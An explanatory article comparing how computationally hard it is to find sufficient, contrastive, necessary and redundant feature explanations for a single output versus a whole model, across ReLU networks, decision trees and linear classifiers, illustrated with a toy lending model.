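# Is It Harder to Explain One Output of a Neural Network or Its Behavior on All Inputs?

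## What is being compared, and how is the difficulty of an explanation measured?

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using numerical weights, often billions of them, which a training procedure sets automatically. Because no programmer writes its rules, people who rely on its outputs need another way to find out where those outputs come from. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to provide one, and it sorts explanations by scope. A local explanation covers the model's output on one input, such as a bank model's rejection of a particular loan application. A global explanation covers the model's behavior on all inputs, or on all inputs in a stated set or distribution. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) calls a model globally interpretable when people can follow its whole logic to every possible outcome, and locally interpretable when they can understand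 only the reasons for a specific decision.

Writers on the subject mostly expect local explanations to be easier to get. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that global explanation is often impossible for complex deep models, but that local analysis is feasible even for those. *Scope of Interpretability*, a section of an online book on interpretable machine learning, attributes the difficulty of global explanation to the limits of human memory, since a model with more than a handful of weights probably won't fit in it. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey for practitioners, adds that a few interactions between features may determine the output near one input, even when the whole model is too complicated to describe.

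Computer scientists have since tested this expectation mathematically by working out how much computation each kind of explanation takes. For neural networks, it holds for some kinds of explanation but not for others. The test requires an exact definition of an explanation and a measure of difficulty.

### Sufficient reasons, for one input and for all

The classifier f reads n features, each with the value 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1. Yes/no features keep the mathematics simple. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), who first worked out much of the comparison in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, note that many of their results carry over to real-valued inputs.

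The running example is a toy lending model with three features: $x_1 = 1$ if the applicant has debts, $x_2 = 1$ if the applicant has a steady income, and $x_3 = 1$ if the application came in online. The output $f(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ is 0 (reject) when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and 1 (approve) otherwise. The output does not depend on $x_3$.

A sufficient reason is a set of input features that, once fixed, determines the output whatever the other features are. Locally, the features in the set keep the values they have in one particular input. Consider the applicant (1,1,0), who has debts and a steady income and applied at a branch. The model approves. Fix the income at 1 and let the other two features vary, and the model still approves every time, so {2} is a sufficient reason. Fix only the debts at 1 and the output can flip, because an applicant with debts and no income gets a rejection. The formula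 for a local sufficient reason S at the input x is

$$\text{for every } z:\quad f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x),$$

where $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ is the input that takes its values from x on the features in S and from z on all the others.

Adding features to a sufficient reason never spoils it, and the set of all features is always a sufficient reason. An answer is therefore worth having only if it is small. Researchers use two standards of smallness. A reason is subset-minimal if no proper part of it is still a sufficient reason, and smallest if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. The standards can come apart. Suppose a different model outputs 1 when $x_1 = 1$, or when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 1. At the input (1,1,1) both {1} and {2,3} are subset-minimal, but only {1} is smallest. (The papers call the smallest ones "cardinally minimal".)

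The lender's model also shows that one output can have several minimal explanations. At (0,1,0), the applicant has no debts and a steady income. Either fact is enough for approval, so {1} and {2} are both minimal. At (1,0,0), the model rejects an applicant who has debts and no steady income. Both facts are needed to guarantee the rejection, so the only minimal explanation is {1,2}.

A global sufficient reason is a set S that works in this way at every input:

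$$\text{for every } x \text{ and every } z:\quad f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x).$$

For the lender, the smallest global sufficient reason is {1,2}. An applicant's debts and income together determine the decision, and neither alone is enough for every applicant. A global sufficient reason lists the features the output depends on but not the rule that connects them to the output, so it gives much less than the understanding of a model's whole logic that the surveys describe.

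### Other questions about a model

Many popular tools instead give each feature an importance score. Sufficient reasons are better suited to measuring difficulty because a given set of features either is one or isn't. The same is true of a few related notions. Each defines an explanation query, a precise question about a model, and we can measure how hard that question is to answer.

A contrastive reason is a set of features that can be changed to change the output. Locally, S is a contrastive reason at x if there is some z with $f(z_S; x_{\bar S}) \neq f(x)$. Globally, S is a contrastive reason if such a z exists for every x. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) pairs sufficient reasons, which answer "what is enough to justify this prediction?", with contrastive reasons, which answer "what must change to flip it?". At a single input, S is sufficient exactly when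 the features outside S do not form a contrastive reason.

A necessary feature is one that belongs to every sufficient reason, and a redundant feature is one that belongs to no subset-minimal sufficient reason. A feature is globally necessary if it is necessary at every input, and globally redundant if it is redundant at every input. An auditor checking a lender's model for fairness, for example, may want to know whether an applicant's gender is redundant.

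Counting completions gives a fraction instead of a yes or no answer. A completion keeps the features in S at their values in x and fills in the rest in any way, and the count is the fraction of completions that leave the output unchanged. At (1,1,0) with only the debts fixed, two of the four completions keep the approval, so the count is one half. The global version also averages over all inputs x. For the same feature it gives three quarters, because applicants without debts are always approved.

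Here are the answers for the lender's model. Rows with $x_3 = 1$ would look the same.

| Input | Output | Subset-minimal sufficient reasons | Subset-minimal contrastive reasons | Necessary features | Redundant features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 1 | {1} | {1} | 1 | 2, 3 |
| (0,1,0) | 1 | {1} and {2} | {1,2} | none | 3 |
| (1,0,0) | 0 | {1,2} | {1} and {2} | 1, 2 | 3 |
| (1,1,0) | 1 | {2} | {2} | 2 | 1, 3 |
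| All inputs | | {1,2} | {1,2} | none | 3 |

Feature 1 is redundant for the applicant (1,1,0) and necessary for the applicant (1,0,0). Only feature 3 is redundant everywhere.

### "There is" and "for every"

Such a table has $2^n$ rows for n features. It is easy to fill in by hand for three features, but its length doubles with each added feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that a 60-digit binary numeral can denote a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. A table for 60 features would have about that many rows, and models with thousands of features are common.

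An algorithm that explains a model does not start from the table, however. It starts from a description of the model, and complexity theorists measure how the number of steps grows with the size of that description, in the worst case over all descriptions of the same size. Three types of model matter here. A linear classifier adds up its features, each multiplied by a weight, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows the matching branch until it arrives at a leaf, which carries the output. A ReLU network consists of layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum and replaces it with zero if it is negative. (The papers call linear classifiers "perceptrons" and ReLU networks "MLPs". Their results on trees cover a slightly more general kind of diagram.)

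All three can express the lender's rule. The linear classifier approves when $x_2 - x_1 \geq 0$. The tree checks debts first, and checks income only if there are debts. The network computes $1 - \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. All three produce the same table, but for larger models a query can be easy with one description and very hard with another.

A yes-or-no problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Complexity theorists treat such problems as feasible to solve. The other classes are easiest to tell apart by the words "there is" and "for every" in their definitions.

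NP contains the problems of the form "is there a y such that ...?", where y is short and a polynomial-time check can confirm it. Whether S is a contrastive reason at x is a question of this kind. If the answer is yes, a single z proves it, because running the model once on the altered input shows that the output changes. Finding that z may still take a long search.

coNP contains the problems of the form "does this hold for every y?". Here it is a "no" that has a short proof, namely one counterexample. Checking whether S is a local sufficient reason has this form, and so, perhaps surprisingly, does checking a global one. The global formula has two occurrences of "for every" in a row, but they amount to one: a counterexample is now a pair of inputs x and z, which is still short and still easy to check. Passing from one input to all inputs does not by itself move a question into a harder class.

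Questions get harder when "there is" and "for every" alternate. For example, a local sufficient reason with at most k features exists if there is a set S of at most k features such that the output stays the same for every z. Even checking a proposed S is a "for every" problem. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, define Σ₂ᵖ as the class of problems with the form "is there an A such that for every B ...?" and Π₂ᵖ as the class with the order reversed, "for every A, is there a B ...?". Checking a global contrastive reason has the reversed form, since it means checking whether every input x has some z that flips the output. A Σ₂ᵖ question can be pictured as a two-move game in which the first player proposes a set S, the second tries to break it with some z, and we ask whether the first player can guarantee a win.

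#P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions there are, and counting completions belongs to it. Complexity theorists believe it to be harder than all the classes above. One ground for this is a theorem that a polynomial-time algorithm with free access to exact counts could also settle every question in Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ.

The form of a question sets only an upper limit on its difficulty, because a particular type of model may allow a shortcut. Checking a local sufficient reason has the coNP form for every type of model, yet for a decision tree it is in P. The algorithm visits every leaf that remains reachable once S is fixed and checks whether they all give the same output. This takes polynomial time because the tree's description lists every leaf. To show that a problem has no such shortcut, theorists prove that it is complete for its class. A problem is hard for a class if every problem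 in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, and complete if it is also in the class. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for everything in NP.

All of this assumes that P differs from NP, which nobody has proved, though nearly everyone in the field believes it. Arora and Barak also prove that if P equaled NP, then Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ would equal P as well, so yes-or-no queries of the kinds above would all count as equally hard.

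### Difficulty as a measure of interpretability

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed using these classes to measure interpretability. People often say that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks, but without defining "interpretable" precisely enough for the claim to be true or false. Under the proposed definition, a type of model is interpretable with respect to a query if answering that query for models of that type takes little computation.

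Their example is a journal whose editors let a machine-learning system reject papers. An author who demands an explanation might hear that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough for acceptance, which is a smallest contrastive reason. A sufficient reason might be that the paper has more than ten pages in a font smaller than 11 points, and any such paper is rejected whatever else it contains. The author might also hear that the journal accepts only one in twenty of the papers that never cite it, which is an explanation based on a count of completions.

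One way to compare two types of model is to ask the same query of both. One type counts as strictly more interpretable for that query if answering it for that type lies in some complexity class, answering it for the other type is hard for a second class, and the first class is strictly contained in the second. The queries are phrased as yes-or-no questions, such as "is there a sufficient reason with at most k features?" A hardness result for this question also applies to the problem of finding the smallest reason, since finding it is at least as hard as saying whether one of a given size exists.

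On most of the queries, the measure ranked linear classifiers and decision trees as more interpretable than ReLU networks, which matches folklore, though which of those two ranks higher depends on the query. This is limited evidence that the measure tracks what people mean by "interpretable", and Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the definitive notion. The measure is worst-case, so a type of model can fare badly on it even if most models of that type are easy to explain. It also depends on the choice of queries and leaves out the person who has to read the answer. For example, the sufficiency check runs in polynomial time on a decision tree with a million leaves, but a person would still find that tree hard to understand.

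Their own queries were all local, although they said the framework would extend to global ones. Four years later Bassan and colleagues extended it, but they compared the local and global versions of a query on one type of model, rather than two types of model on one query. Suppose the local version lies in a class K₁ and the global version in a class K₂. The type of model is strictly more locally interpretable for that query if K₁ is strictly contained in K₂ and the global version is hard for K₂. It is strictly more globally interpretable if K₂ is strictly contained in K₁ and the local version is hard for K₁. When both versions are complete for the same class, neither label applies, even if one takes a hundred times longer to answer on every real network. The labels describe a whole type of model, such as ReLU networks or decision trees, not a particular trained model.

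For a neural network, finding the smallest sufficient reason for one input can be harder than finding the smallest global one, although ReLU networks are commonly expected to be more locally interpretable in these terms, whatever the query. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* contains the remark that whoever can interpret a model globally can explain any single prediction. This is literally true for sufficient reasons, since a global sufficient reason is by definition a local one at every input. It seems to follow that the global problem is at least as hard as the local one, but the smallest global reason may not be the smallest local one. The lender's global reason {1,2} is sufficient for the applicant (1,1,0), but so is {2} alone. An algorithm that has found the smallest global reason may therefore still have to search for the smallest local reason.

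## What makes one output of a neural network hard to explain?

The lender's model has three features, so anyone can find the smallest reason for one of its decisions by trying all eight sets of features. With a thousand features, there are too many sets to try. If the usual assumptions of complexity theory hold, no polynomial-time method can find the smallest reason for every ReLU network's decisions. Barceló and colleagues proved most of the results behind this claim.

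### Turning a formula into a network

To show that checking a sufficient reason is not just in coNP but complete for it, Barceló and colleagues proved that a ReLU network can compute any Boolean formula, meaning any expression that combines yes/no variables with "and", "or" and "not". Each connective needs only a unit or two:

- "not a" is max(0, 1 − a)
- "a and b" is max(0, a + b − 1)
- "a or b" is "not (not a and not b)", which uses the two rules above

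The lender approves applicants who have no debts or have a steady income, which is the formula "(not x₁) or x₂". Without "or", the formula becomes "not (x₁ and not x₂)". One unit computes "not x₂" as max(0, 1 − x₂). A second unit computes "x₁ and not x₂" as max(0, x₁ + (1 − x₂) − 1), which simplifies to max(0, x₁ − x₂). This unit equals 1 for exactly the applicants the lender rejects. The last unit negates it and gives 1 − max(0, x₁ − x₂), the same network as before. Longer formulas need more units, but translating them into networks always takes polynomial time.

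Deciding whether a formula is true for all values of its variables is a standard coNP-complete problem, and we can solve it by checking a sufficient reason. We translate the formula into a network and run it on the all-zeros input. If the output is 0, the formula is not always true. If the output is 1, we check whether the empty set is a sufficient reason for that output. The empty set fixes no input values, so it is sufficient only if the network outputs 1 on every input, which means the formula is always true. The lender's formula fails this test because an applicant with debts and no income is rejected. The formula "(not x₁) or x₂ or x₁" passes. Checking sufficient reasons in ReLU networks is therefore coNP-complete.

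Checking a sufficient reason is easy for a linear classifier because each feature pushes the total up or down by a fixed amount. An algorithm can find the completion most likely to flip the output by setting each free feature, one at a time, to its less favorable value. This method no longer works when two linear classifiers vote together. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that the check is coNP-complete even for two classifiers. They also argue that it stays coNP-complete for ReLU networks with real-valued inputs.

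A network built from a difficult formula may look nothing like a trained one, and we need experiments to find out how hard the check is on trained networks.

### Flipping one feature, or as few as possible

A necessary feature belongs to every sufficient reason. An output can have a huge number of sufficient reasons, but testing whether feature i is necessary takes only one extra run of the network, with i flipped and the other features unchanged. If the output changes, fixing all the other features does not guarantee the original output, so fixing only some of them cannot guarantee it either. Every sufficient reason must therefore contain i. If the output stays the same, the other features form a sufficient reason without i, so i is not necessary.

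Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025) state this for any model in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*. The test takes one run for each value the feature can take, so testing all n yes/no features of a network takes n + 1 runs. A real-valued feature has infinitely many possible values, but if the model only compares the feature with thresholds, as a decision tree does, trying one value from each interval between thresholds is enough.

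The test is cheap, but it can come up empty, as it does for the lender's applicant (0,1,0).

Finding the smallest change that flips the output is harder. Deciding whether changing at most k features can flip it is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The proof uses the vertex cover problem, which asks whether, in a drawing of dots joined by lines, at most k dots can be chosen so that every line has a chosen dot on at least one end. For a triangle, the matching formula is "(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) and (x₁ or x₃)". A ReLU network can compute this formula, and its output at (0,0,0) is 0. Flipping the output means setting enough features to 1 to make every bracket true, which is the same as choosing dots that touch every line. For the triangle, this takes two features. Vertex cover is NP-complete, so deciding whether a small change can flip the output is at least as hard.

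All the hardness results of Barceló and colleagues hold for networks with only a few layers, so ordinary complexity classes cannot separate shallow networks from deep ones. They found a separation using a finer theory of complexity, which treats k as a small number considered separately from the size of the network. If the weights are short numbers and the classes in that theory differ, networks with 6 layers are strictly more interpretable on the smallest-change query than networks with 36.

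### Finding a smallest sufficient reason

Finding a smallest sufficient reason is difficult in two ways. There are many candidates, since 1,000 features contain about 2.6 × 10²³ different sets of ten, and checking even one candidate is coNP-complete. Barceló and colleagues proved that deciding whether a reason with at most k features exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm could always find a smallest reason, even with a tool that checked any candidate instantly.

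The two difficulties do not by themselves rule out a shortcut, so the result needs a proof. The proof starts from a problem that the computer scientist Christopher Umans had shown to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Given a formula that lists alternatives, such as "x₁, or (x₂ and x₃)", the problem is to decide whether some set of at most k conditions from the last alternative guarantees that the formula is true. In this example the answer for k = 1 is no, since neither x₂ nor x₃ is enough alone.

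Translating the formula directly into a network can give the wrong answer. At the input (1,1,1), the set {1} is a sufficient reason with one feature, but x₁ is not part of the last alternative. Barceló and colleagues solved this by making k + 1 copies of every variable outside the last alternative and requiring the formula to hold for each copy. With k = 1, the example becomes "(x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)) and (x₁′ or (x₂ and x₃))". Fixing x₁ now leaves x₁′ free, so x₁ alone is no longer a sufficient reason. A reason with at most k features contains no outside variables from at least one copy, so the outside variables never help, and the two questions have the same answer.

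Testing whether a feature is redundant involves a similar search. Feature i is *not* redundant if removing it from some sufficient reason S leaves a set that is no longer sufficient, because any subset-minimal reason inside S must then contain i. Proving this requires finding such an S and showing that it works for every z, which again has the Σ₂ᵖ form. Testing for redundancy is the complementary problem, so it has the Π₂ᵖ form.

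Bassan and colleagues, in their 2024 comparison of local and global queries, list redundancy as Π₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks. Membership in Π₂ᵖ is well established, but the hardness claim is less certain because it relies on a 2021 proof by Xuanxiang Huang and others, in which Bassan and colleagues reported a gap in 2025. The proof adds an extra variable to each part of a formula and assumes that reasons contain only these extra variables, when they can also contain the original ones. The 2025 paper gives a sound alternative proof for the smallest-reason query but does not cover redundancy. Redundancy in networks is still at least coNP-hard, because it is coNP-hard for linear classifiers.

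### The same questions for trees and linear classifiers

In a decision tree, it is easy to check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason for an output, but hard to find a smallest such set. For a given input, each leaf with the opposite output has a list of features on its path whose values would have to change for the input to arrive there. A set of features is a sufficient reason exactly when it includes at least one feature from each of these lists, since fixing that feature blocks the path.

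The lender's tree has one rejecting leaf, which requires debts and no income. The applicant (0,1,0) has an income and no debts, so the list is {1,2}, and holding either feature fixed is enough to guarantee acceptance. The applicant (1,1,0) has both an income and debts, so the list is {2}, and the income must be held fixed.

The hitting set problem is to choose the fewest items that include at least one from every list, and it is NP-complete. Capdevielle and Cifuentes show that any collection of lists can arise from a tree. For each list, the tree outputs 0 on the input with zeros on that list and ones elsewhere, and it outputs 1 on all other inputs. At the input with all ones, the sufficient reasons are exactly the sets that include at least one item from every list. Finding a smallest reason is therefore NP-complete for trees, as Barceló and colleagues had already proved in a different way.

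The lists make the other queries easy to answer. The shortest list gives the smallest change that flips the output. To find the redundant features, we remove every list that contains another list. A feature is redundant if it appears in none of the remaining lists.

Testing for redundancy takes polynomial time for decision trees, as Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) also note in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*. Bassan and colleagues' 2024 table gives redundancy as coNP-complete in its tree column, but that column covers more general diagrams, in which branches can merge again. A small diagram of this kind can have exponentially many paths, and so exponentially many lists.

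For a linear classifier, a greedy algorithm finds a smallest sufficient reason. Suppose a lender gives 4 points for a steady income, 3 for savings and 1 for a guarantor, subtracts 2 for debts, and approves applicants with at least 3 points. An applicant with a steady income and savings, but no debts or guarantor, gets 7 points and is approved.

1. Work out the worst total with nothing fixed. That is −2, for someone with debts and nothing else.
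2. Work out how much fixing each feature at the applicant's value raises this worst total. Income raises it by 4, savings by 3, the absence of debts by 2, and the absence of a guarantor by 0.
3. Fix the features in descending order until the worst total reaches the threshold. Income brings it to 2 and savings to 5, which is enough.

No single feature could have closed the gap of 5 points. In general, no set of k features raises the worst total more than the k highest-ranked features do, so the algorithm never needs to try other combinations. In a network, the effect of fixing one feature can depend on all the others, so no such ranking exists.

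Some queries are hard even for linear classifiers. In a classifier with feature weights 3, 5, 7 and ½ and a threshold of 8¼, the fourth feature belongs to a minimal reason at the input with all ones, because 3 + 5 falls just short of the threshold and the extra ½ makes up the difference. If the threshold is 9¼ instead, the fourth feature is redundant, because no selection from 3, 5 and 7 adds up to 9. Testing whether a feature is redundant therefore includes the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total. Bassan and colleagues used this to prove that the test is coNP-complete for linear classifiers.

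| Local query | ReLU network | Decision tree | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is S a sufficient reason? | coNP-complete | P | P |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete | P |
| Can changing at most k features flip the output? | NP-complete | P | P |
| Is feature i redundant? | Π₂ᵖ-complete (hardness proof disputed) | P | coNP-complete |
| Is feature i necessary? | P | P | P |
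| How many completions keep the output? | #P-complete | P | #P-complete |

The last row matters for probabilistic reasons, which may fail on a small share of completions. Networks and linear classifiers fall in the same complexity class in that row, but Barceló and colleagues found that a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count for a linear classifier as closely as desired, while under standard assumptions no such algorithm exists for networks.

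### Many minimal reasons, and how to find one

Suppose a network has five binary input features and outputs the majority value. If all five are 1, any three of them guarantee the output and no two do. The output therefore has ten subset-minimal reasons, one for each way of choosing three features from five, and all ten are also the smallest possible. If only four features match the output, there are four minimal reasons. If only three match, there is one, and all three features in it are necessary.

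The number of minimal reasons for a unanimous vote of n features grows in proportion to 2ⁿ/√n. For 101 features, it is about 2 × 10²⁹. Bassan and colleagues prove this growth using a nearly identical rule.

Having so many minimal reasons limits how much a reader can learn from any one of them. In the five-way vote, {1,2,3} and {3,4,5} explain the same output equally well but share only feature 3. Summarizing all the minimal reasons is also hard. Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that, even for decision trees, counting the minimal reasons that contain a given feature is #P-complete. Deciding whether some minimal reason contains every feature on a given list is NP-complete.

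Finding a smallest reason is hard when the minimal reasons differ in size and nothing guides the search toward the small ones. A large number of minimal reasons does not by itself make it hard. The majority vote, for example, is a linear classifier, and any three agreeing features form a smallest reason.

Finding *some* subset-minimal reason is much easier. Greedy deletion starts with all the features and goes through them one at a time, deleting each one if the remaining set is still sufficient. One pass is enough, because a feature that was indispensable in a larger set is still indispensable after further deletions.

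The method needs one sufficiency check per feature, so it takes polynomial time for trees and linear classifiers. For a network, each check is still coNP-complete, but 1,000 features require 1,000 checks instead of a search through 10²³ candidates. Neural network verification programs can do these checks for some trained networks.

The reason the algorithm finds depends on the order in which it tries to delete features. For the rule "x₁, or (x₂ and x₃)" at the input (1,1,1), it ends with {2,3} if it tries feature 1 first and with {1} if it tries feature 1 last. If the rule had 999 features joined by "and" in place of "x₂ and x₃", trying feature 1 first would give a reason with 999 features, although {1} would be enough. The algorithm always finds a smallest reason if it first deletes all the features outside that reason, but finding such an order is as hard as finding a smallest reason.

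## Why can the whole network be easier to explain than one output?

For one output, greedy deletion can end with a reason of 999 features when a single feature would have been enough, because the result depends on the order of deletion. For the whole model the order makes no difference. Greedy deletion then always ends with the same set, and no global sufficient reason is smaller. Bassan and colleagues proved this in their 2024 comparison of local and global queries, and it explains most of the gaps in this table:

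| Query | Type of model | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | ReLU network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| | Decision tree | NP-complete | P |
| Is feature i redundant? | ReLU network | Π₂ᵖ-complete (hardness proof disputed) | coNP-complete |
| | Decision tree | P | P |

If the complexity classes differ as nearly everyone in the field believes, finding a smallest global reason is strictly easier computationally than finding a smallest local one, for both networks and trees. A global reason must guarantee the output at every input, while a local reason must do so at only one. The stronger requirement makes the search easier because it rules out so many sets of features that exactly one minimal set remains, so an algorithm doesn't have to find the smallest of many.

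### Only one minimal set

Here, a feature matters if flipping it alone changes the output for at least one input. In the lending model, debts matter because the model approves (0,0,0) but rejects (1,0,0). Income matters because the model rejects (1,0,0) but approves (1,1,0). The application channel doesn't matter because flipping it never changes the output. Capdevielle and Cifuentes call a feature that matters "useful", and Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, calls it "relevant".

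Let D be the set of all features that matter. The proof that D is the only minimal global reason takes two steps.

1. Every global sufficient reason contains D. Suppose a set S leaves out a feature i that matters. Then two inputs exist that differ only in i and get different outputs. They agree on everything in S, so the features in S do not determine the output.
2. D is itself a global sufficient reason. Take any two inputs x and z that agree on D, and turn x into z by changing one feature at a time. Every feature that changes lies outside D, so none of the changes affects the output, and x and z get the same one.

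D is therefore a global sufficient reason contained in every other one. This makes it the only subset-minimal one and also the smallest, so the two standards of smallness give the same set.

In the five-way majority vote, when all five features are 1, the output has ten minimal reasons of three features each. Over all inputs, there is one minimal reason, and it contains all five features, because each feature determines the output when the other four split two against two.

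Bassan and colleagues proved uniqueness differently, and their proof also shows why uniqueness fails for single outputs. They showed that if S and T are both global sufficient reasons, so is their overlap. Simas gives a short version of the argument. Suppose x and z agree on the overlap, and let t be the input with x's values on S and z's values everywhere else. Since t agrees with x on S, it gets the same output as x. It also agrees with z on T, because any feature of T that lies in S is in the overlap, where x and z agree. So t also gets the same output as z, which means x and z have the same output.

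This argument fails for the applicant (0,1,0), who has no debts and a steady income. Here {1} and {2} are both sufficient, but their overlap is the empty set, which is not. The step that fails is the comparison of t with z. If z is (1,0,0), then t is (0,0,0), and neither t nor z has an income. A global reason {2} would have to determine the output for people without an income too, but the local reason {2} only covers people who have one.

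Uniqueness holds for real-valued features as well as yes/no ones, but the proof needs every combination of feature values to count as an input. Uniqueness can fail if the explanation covers only realistic inputs, or if the output only has to stay the same on average.

For one output, a feature can be neither necessary nor redundant, like each vote in the unanimous five-way case. Bassan and colleagues proved that, across all inputs, a feature is either necessary for at least one output or redundant for every output. Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove a version of this: if a feature belongs to any subset-minimal reason for one output, it is necessary for at least one output. To see why, let i belong to a subset-minimal reason S for the output at x. Without i, the set no longer suffices, so some input z agrees with x on the rest of S but gets a different output. If we change feature i in z to its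 value in x, the new input agrees with x on all of S and must get x's output. Changing i alone therefore changes the output at z, so i is necessary there.

### One check per feature

To find the smallest global reason for a network, then, we check for each feature whether flipping it ever changes the output. A feature is globally redundant exactly when flipping it never changes the output. Deciding this is in coNP, because a single input where the flip changes the output proves that the feature is not redundant.

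The yes-or-no version, "is there a global sufficient reason with at most k features?", is also in coNP, because a "no" answer has a short proof. The proof lists k + 1 features and, for each one, an input where flipping that feature changes the output. For example, two inputs show that no single feature is enough to determine the lender's decisions. At (0,0,0), adding debts leads to a rejection, and at (1,1,0), taking away the income does.

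Both questions are coNP-hard for networks in general. When k = 0, the first question is whether the empty set is a global sufficient reason, which is true exactly when the network gives the same output on every input. The translation of formulas into networks that made the local check coNP-complete makes this question coNP-complete too. For redundancy, we can add a new variable y and build the network for "the formula, or y". Flipping y changes the output only where the formula is false, so y is redundant exactly when the formula is always true. Bassan and colleagues used a longer proof based on the subset sum problem, which also works for linear classifiers.

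Simas proves a closely related result, that for functions given as compact circuits, even checking whether one input feature is unnecessary is coNP-complete. He distinguishes unnecessary features from unused ones. If every weight on a feature is zero, the network's weights show that it is unused. But a lending network could add $x_3$ in one unit and subtract it in another, so that the feature is used but never affects the output. In a large network, such cancellations can run through many units, and only a proof about all inputs can establish that the feature is unnecessary.

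The global query doesn't have to search for a set S, as the local one does, because D is the only candidate worth considering. For 1,000 features, 1,000 checks find the smallest global reason. We can run them in any order or all at once, because whether one feature matters doesn't depend on whether another does. For a single output, the same number of checks guarantees only a subset-minimal reason.

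In this theory, the global query is easier when the explanation has to be the smallest possible. Someone who is content with any subset-minimal reason for one output may well get it sooner than the global list. A local check fixes some of the features and searches over the rest in one copy of the network, while a global check searches over all inputs and compares two copies, one with the feature flipped. Both checks are coNP-complete, but the global check is the larger problem for a verification program.

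Bassan and colleagues also classify neural networks as strictly more globally interpretable for redundancy, but this relies on the disputed hardness proof for the local query. Without that proof, the local and global queries could be equally hard.

### Comparing the leaves of a tree

The global questions become easy for decision trees. Bassan and colleagues' algorithm compares each pair of leaves that have different outputs. Two leaves conflict on a feature if the tree tests it on the way to both, with opposite results. If some pair does not conflict on any feature in S, we can construct two inputs that have the same values on S but reach different leaves and so get different outputs. In that case S is not a global sufficient reason. If every such pair conflicts on some feature in S, two inputs that agree on S always get the same output, so S is a global sufficient reason.

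The lender's tree has three leaves:

- no debts: approve
- debts and an income: approve
- debts and no income: reject

The rejecting leaf conflicts with the "no debts" leaf on feature 1 and with the "debts and an income" leaf on feature 2. A global sufficient reason must therefore contain both features, and {1,2} is enough. A computer can quickly check all 499,500 pairs of leaves in a tree with 1,000 leaves.

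For one output of a tree, a sufficient reason also had to include at least one feature from each of several lists, and choosing the fewest features that do so was NP-complete. The global problem is easier, even though the conflicts between leaves form lists of the same kind. Suppose the lender's tree also asked applicants without debts about their income. The tree would then have four leaves, and the rejecting leaf would conflict with the three approving ones on {1}, on {2} and on {1,2}. The list {1,2} adds no new requirement, because any set that includes a feature from each of the other two lists also includes one from {1,2}.

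In every tree, each feature that matters has a list to itself. If feature i matters, flipping it in some input leads to a leaf with a different output, and the old and new leaves can conflict only on i. An algorithm can therefore collect the features that stand alone on a list and ignore the longer lists. For a single output, a list of two features may have no shorter list inside it, and then the algorithm has to choose between the two.

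Bassan and colleagues state these results for free binary decision diagrams, a more general type of model than trees, in which branches can merge again. Their proof treats each leaf as the end of one path, which is correct for trees. In a diagram, exponentially many paths can lead to the same leaf, so comparing all pairs of paths could take exponential time. Capdevielle and Cifuentes show that checking whether a feature ever matters is as hard as checking whether two diagrams compute the same function. A feature never matters exactly when the diagram with that feature set to 0 computes the same function as the diagram with it set to 1. Conversely, we can compare any two diagrams by putting a new feature on top that selects one or the other, then checking whether this new feature matters. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm that always correctly decides whether two diagrams compute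 the same function, so the global results hold for trees but remain open for diagrams.

Bassan and colleagues also report that redundant features are harder to identify locally than globally in decision trees, but that gap, too, applies to the diagrams rather than to trees. For trees, Capdevielle and Cifuentes bound the time of the local test by the number of features times the square of the tree's size, and a global test that compares all pairs of leaves has the same bound.

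### Flipping features one at a time

The contrastive reasons of all inputs are the counterpart of these lists in any model, even one without leaves. A contrastive reason for an input is a set of features whose change can flip the model's output on that input. A set S is a global sufficient reason exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason of every input. Bassan and colleagues call this a duality between local and global explanations.

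The proof has two cases. If S shares no feature with some contrastive reason C at an input x, then some change to the features in C flips the output while the features in S keep their values, so S does not guarantee the output at x. If S shares a feature with every contrastive reason, then the features outside S cannot form a contrastive reason at any input, so changing them never flips the output and S is sufficient at every input.

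The smallest global sufficient reason is therefore the smallest set that hits every local contrastive reason, which is the hitting set problem again. It is easy to solve here because whenever changing several features together flips the output, changing just one of them flips it at some input. If we change the features one at a time, the output must flip at some step, and only one feature changes at that step.

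For the applicant (0,1,0), adding debts and removing the income together turns an approval into a rejection, but neither change does so alone. So {1,2} is a subset-minimal contrastive reason for this applicant. Adding the debts first gives (1,1,0), where removing the income flips the output, so feature 2 alone is a contrastive reason there. Removing the income first gives (0,0,0), where feature 1 alone is a contrastive reason. More generally, every contrastive reason with several features contains a feature that is a contrastive reason by itself at some other input. Over all inputs, the minimal contrastive reasons are therefore single features, and the only way to hit a set with one element is to include that element.

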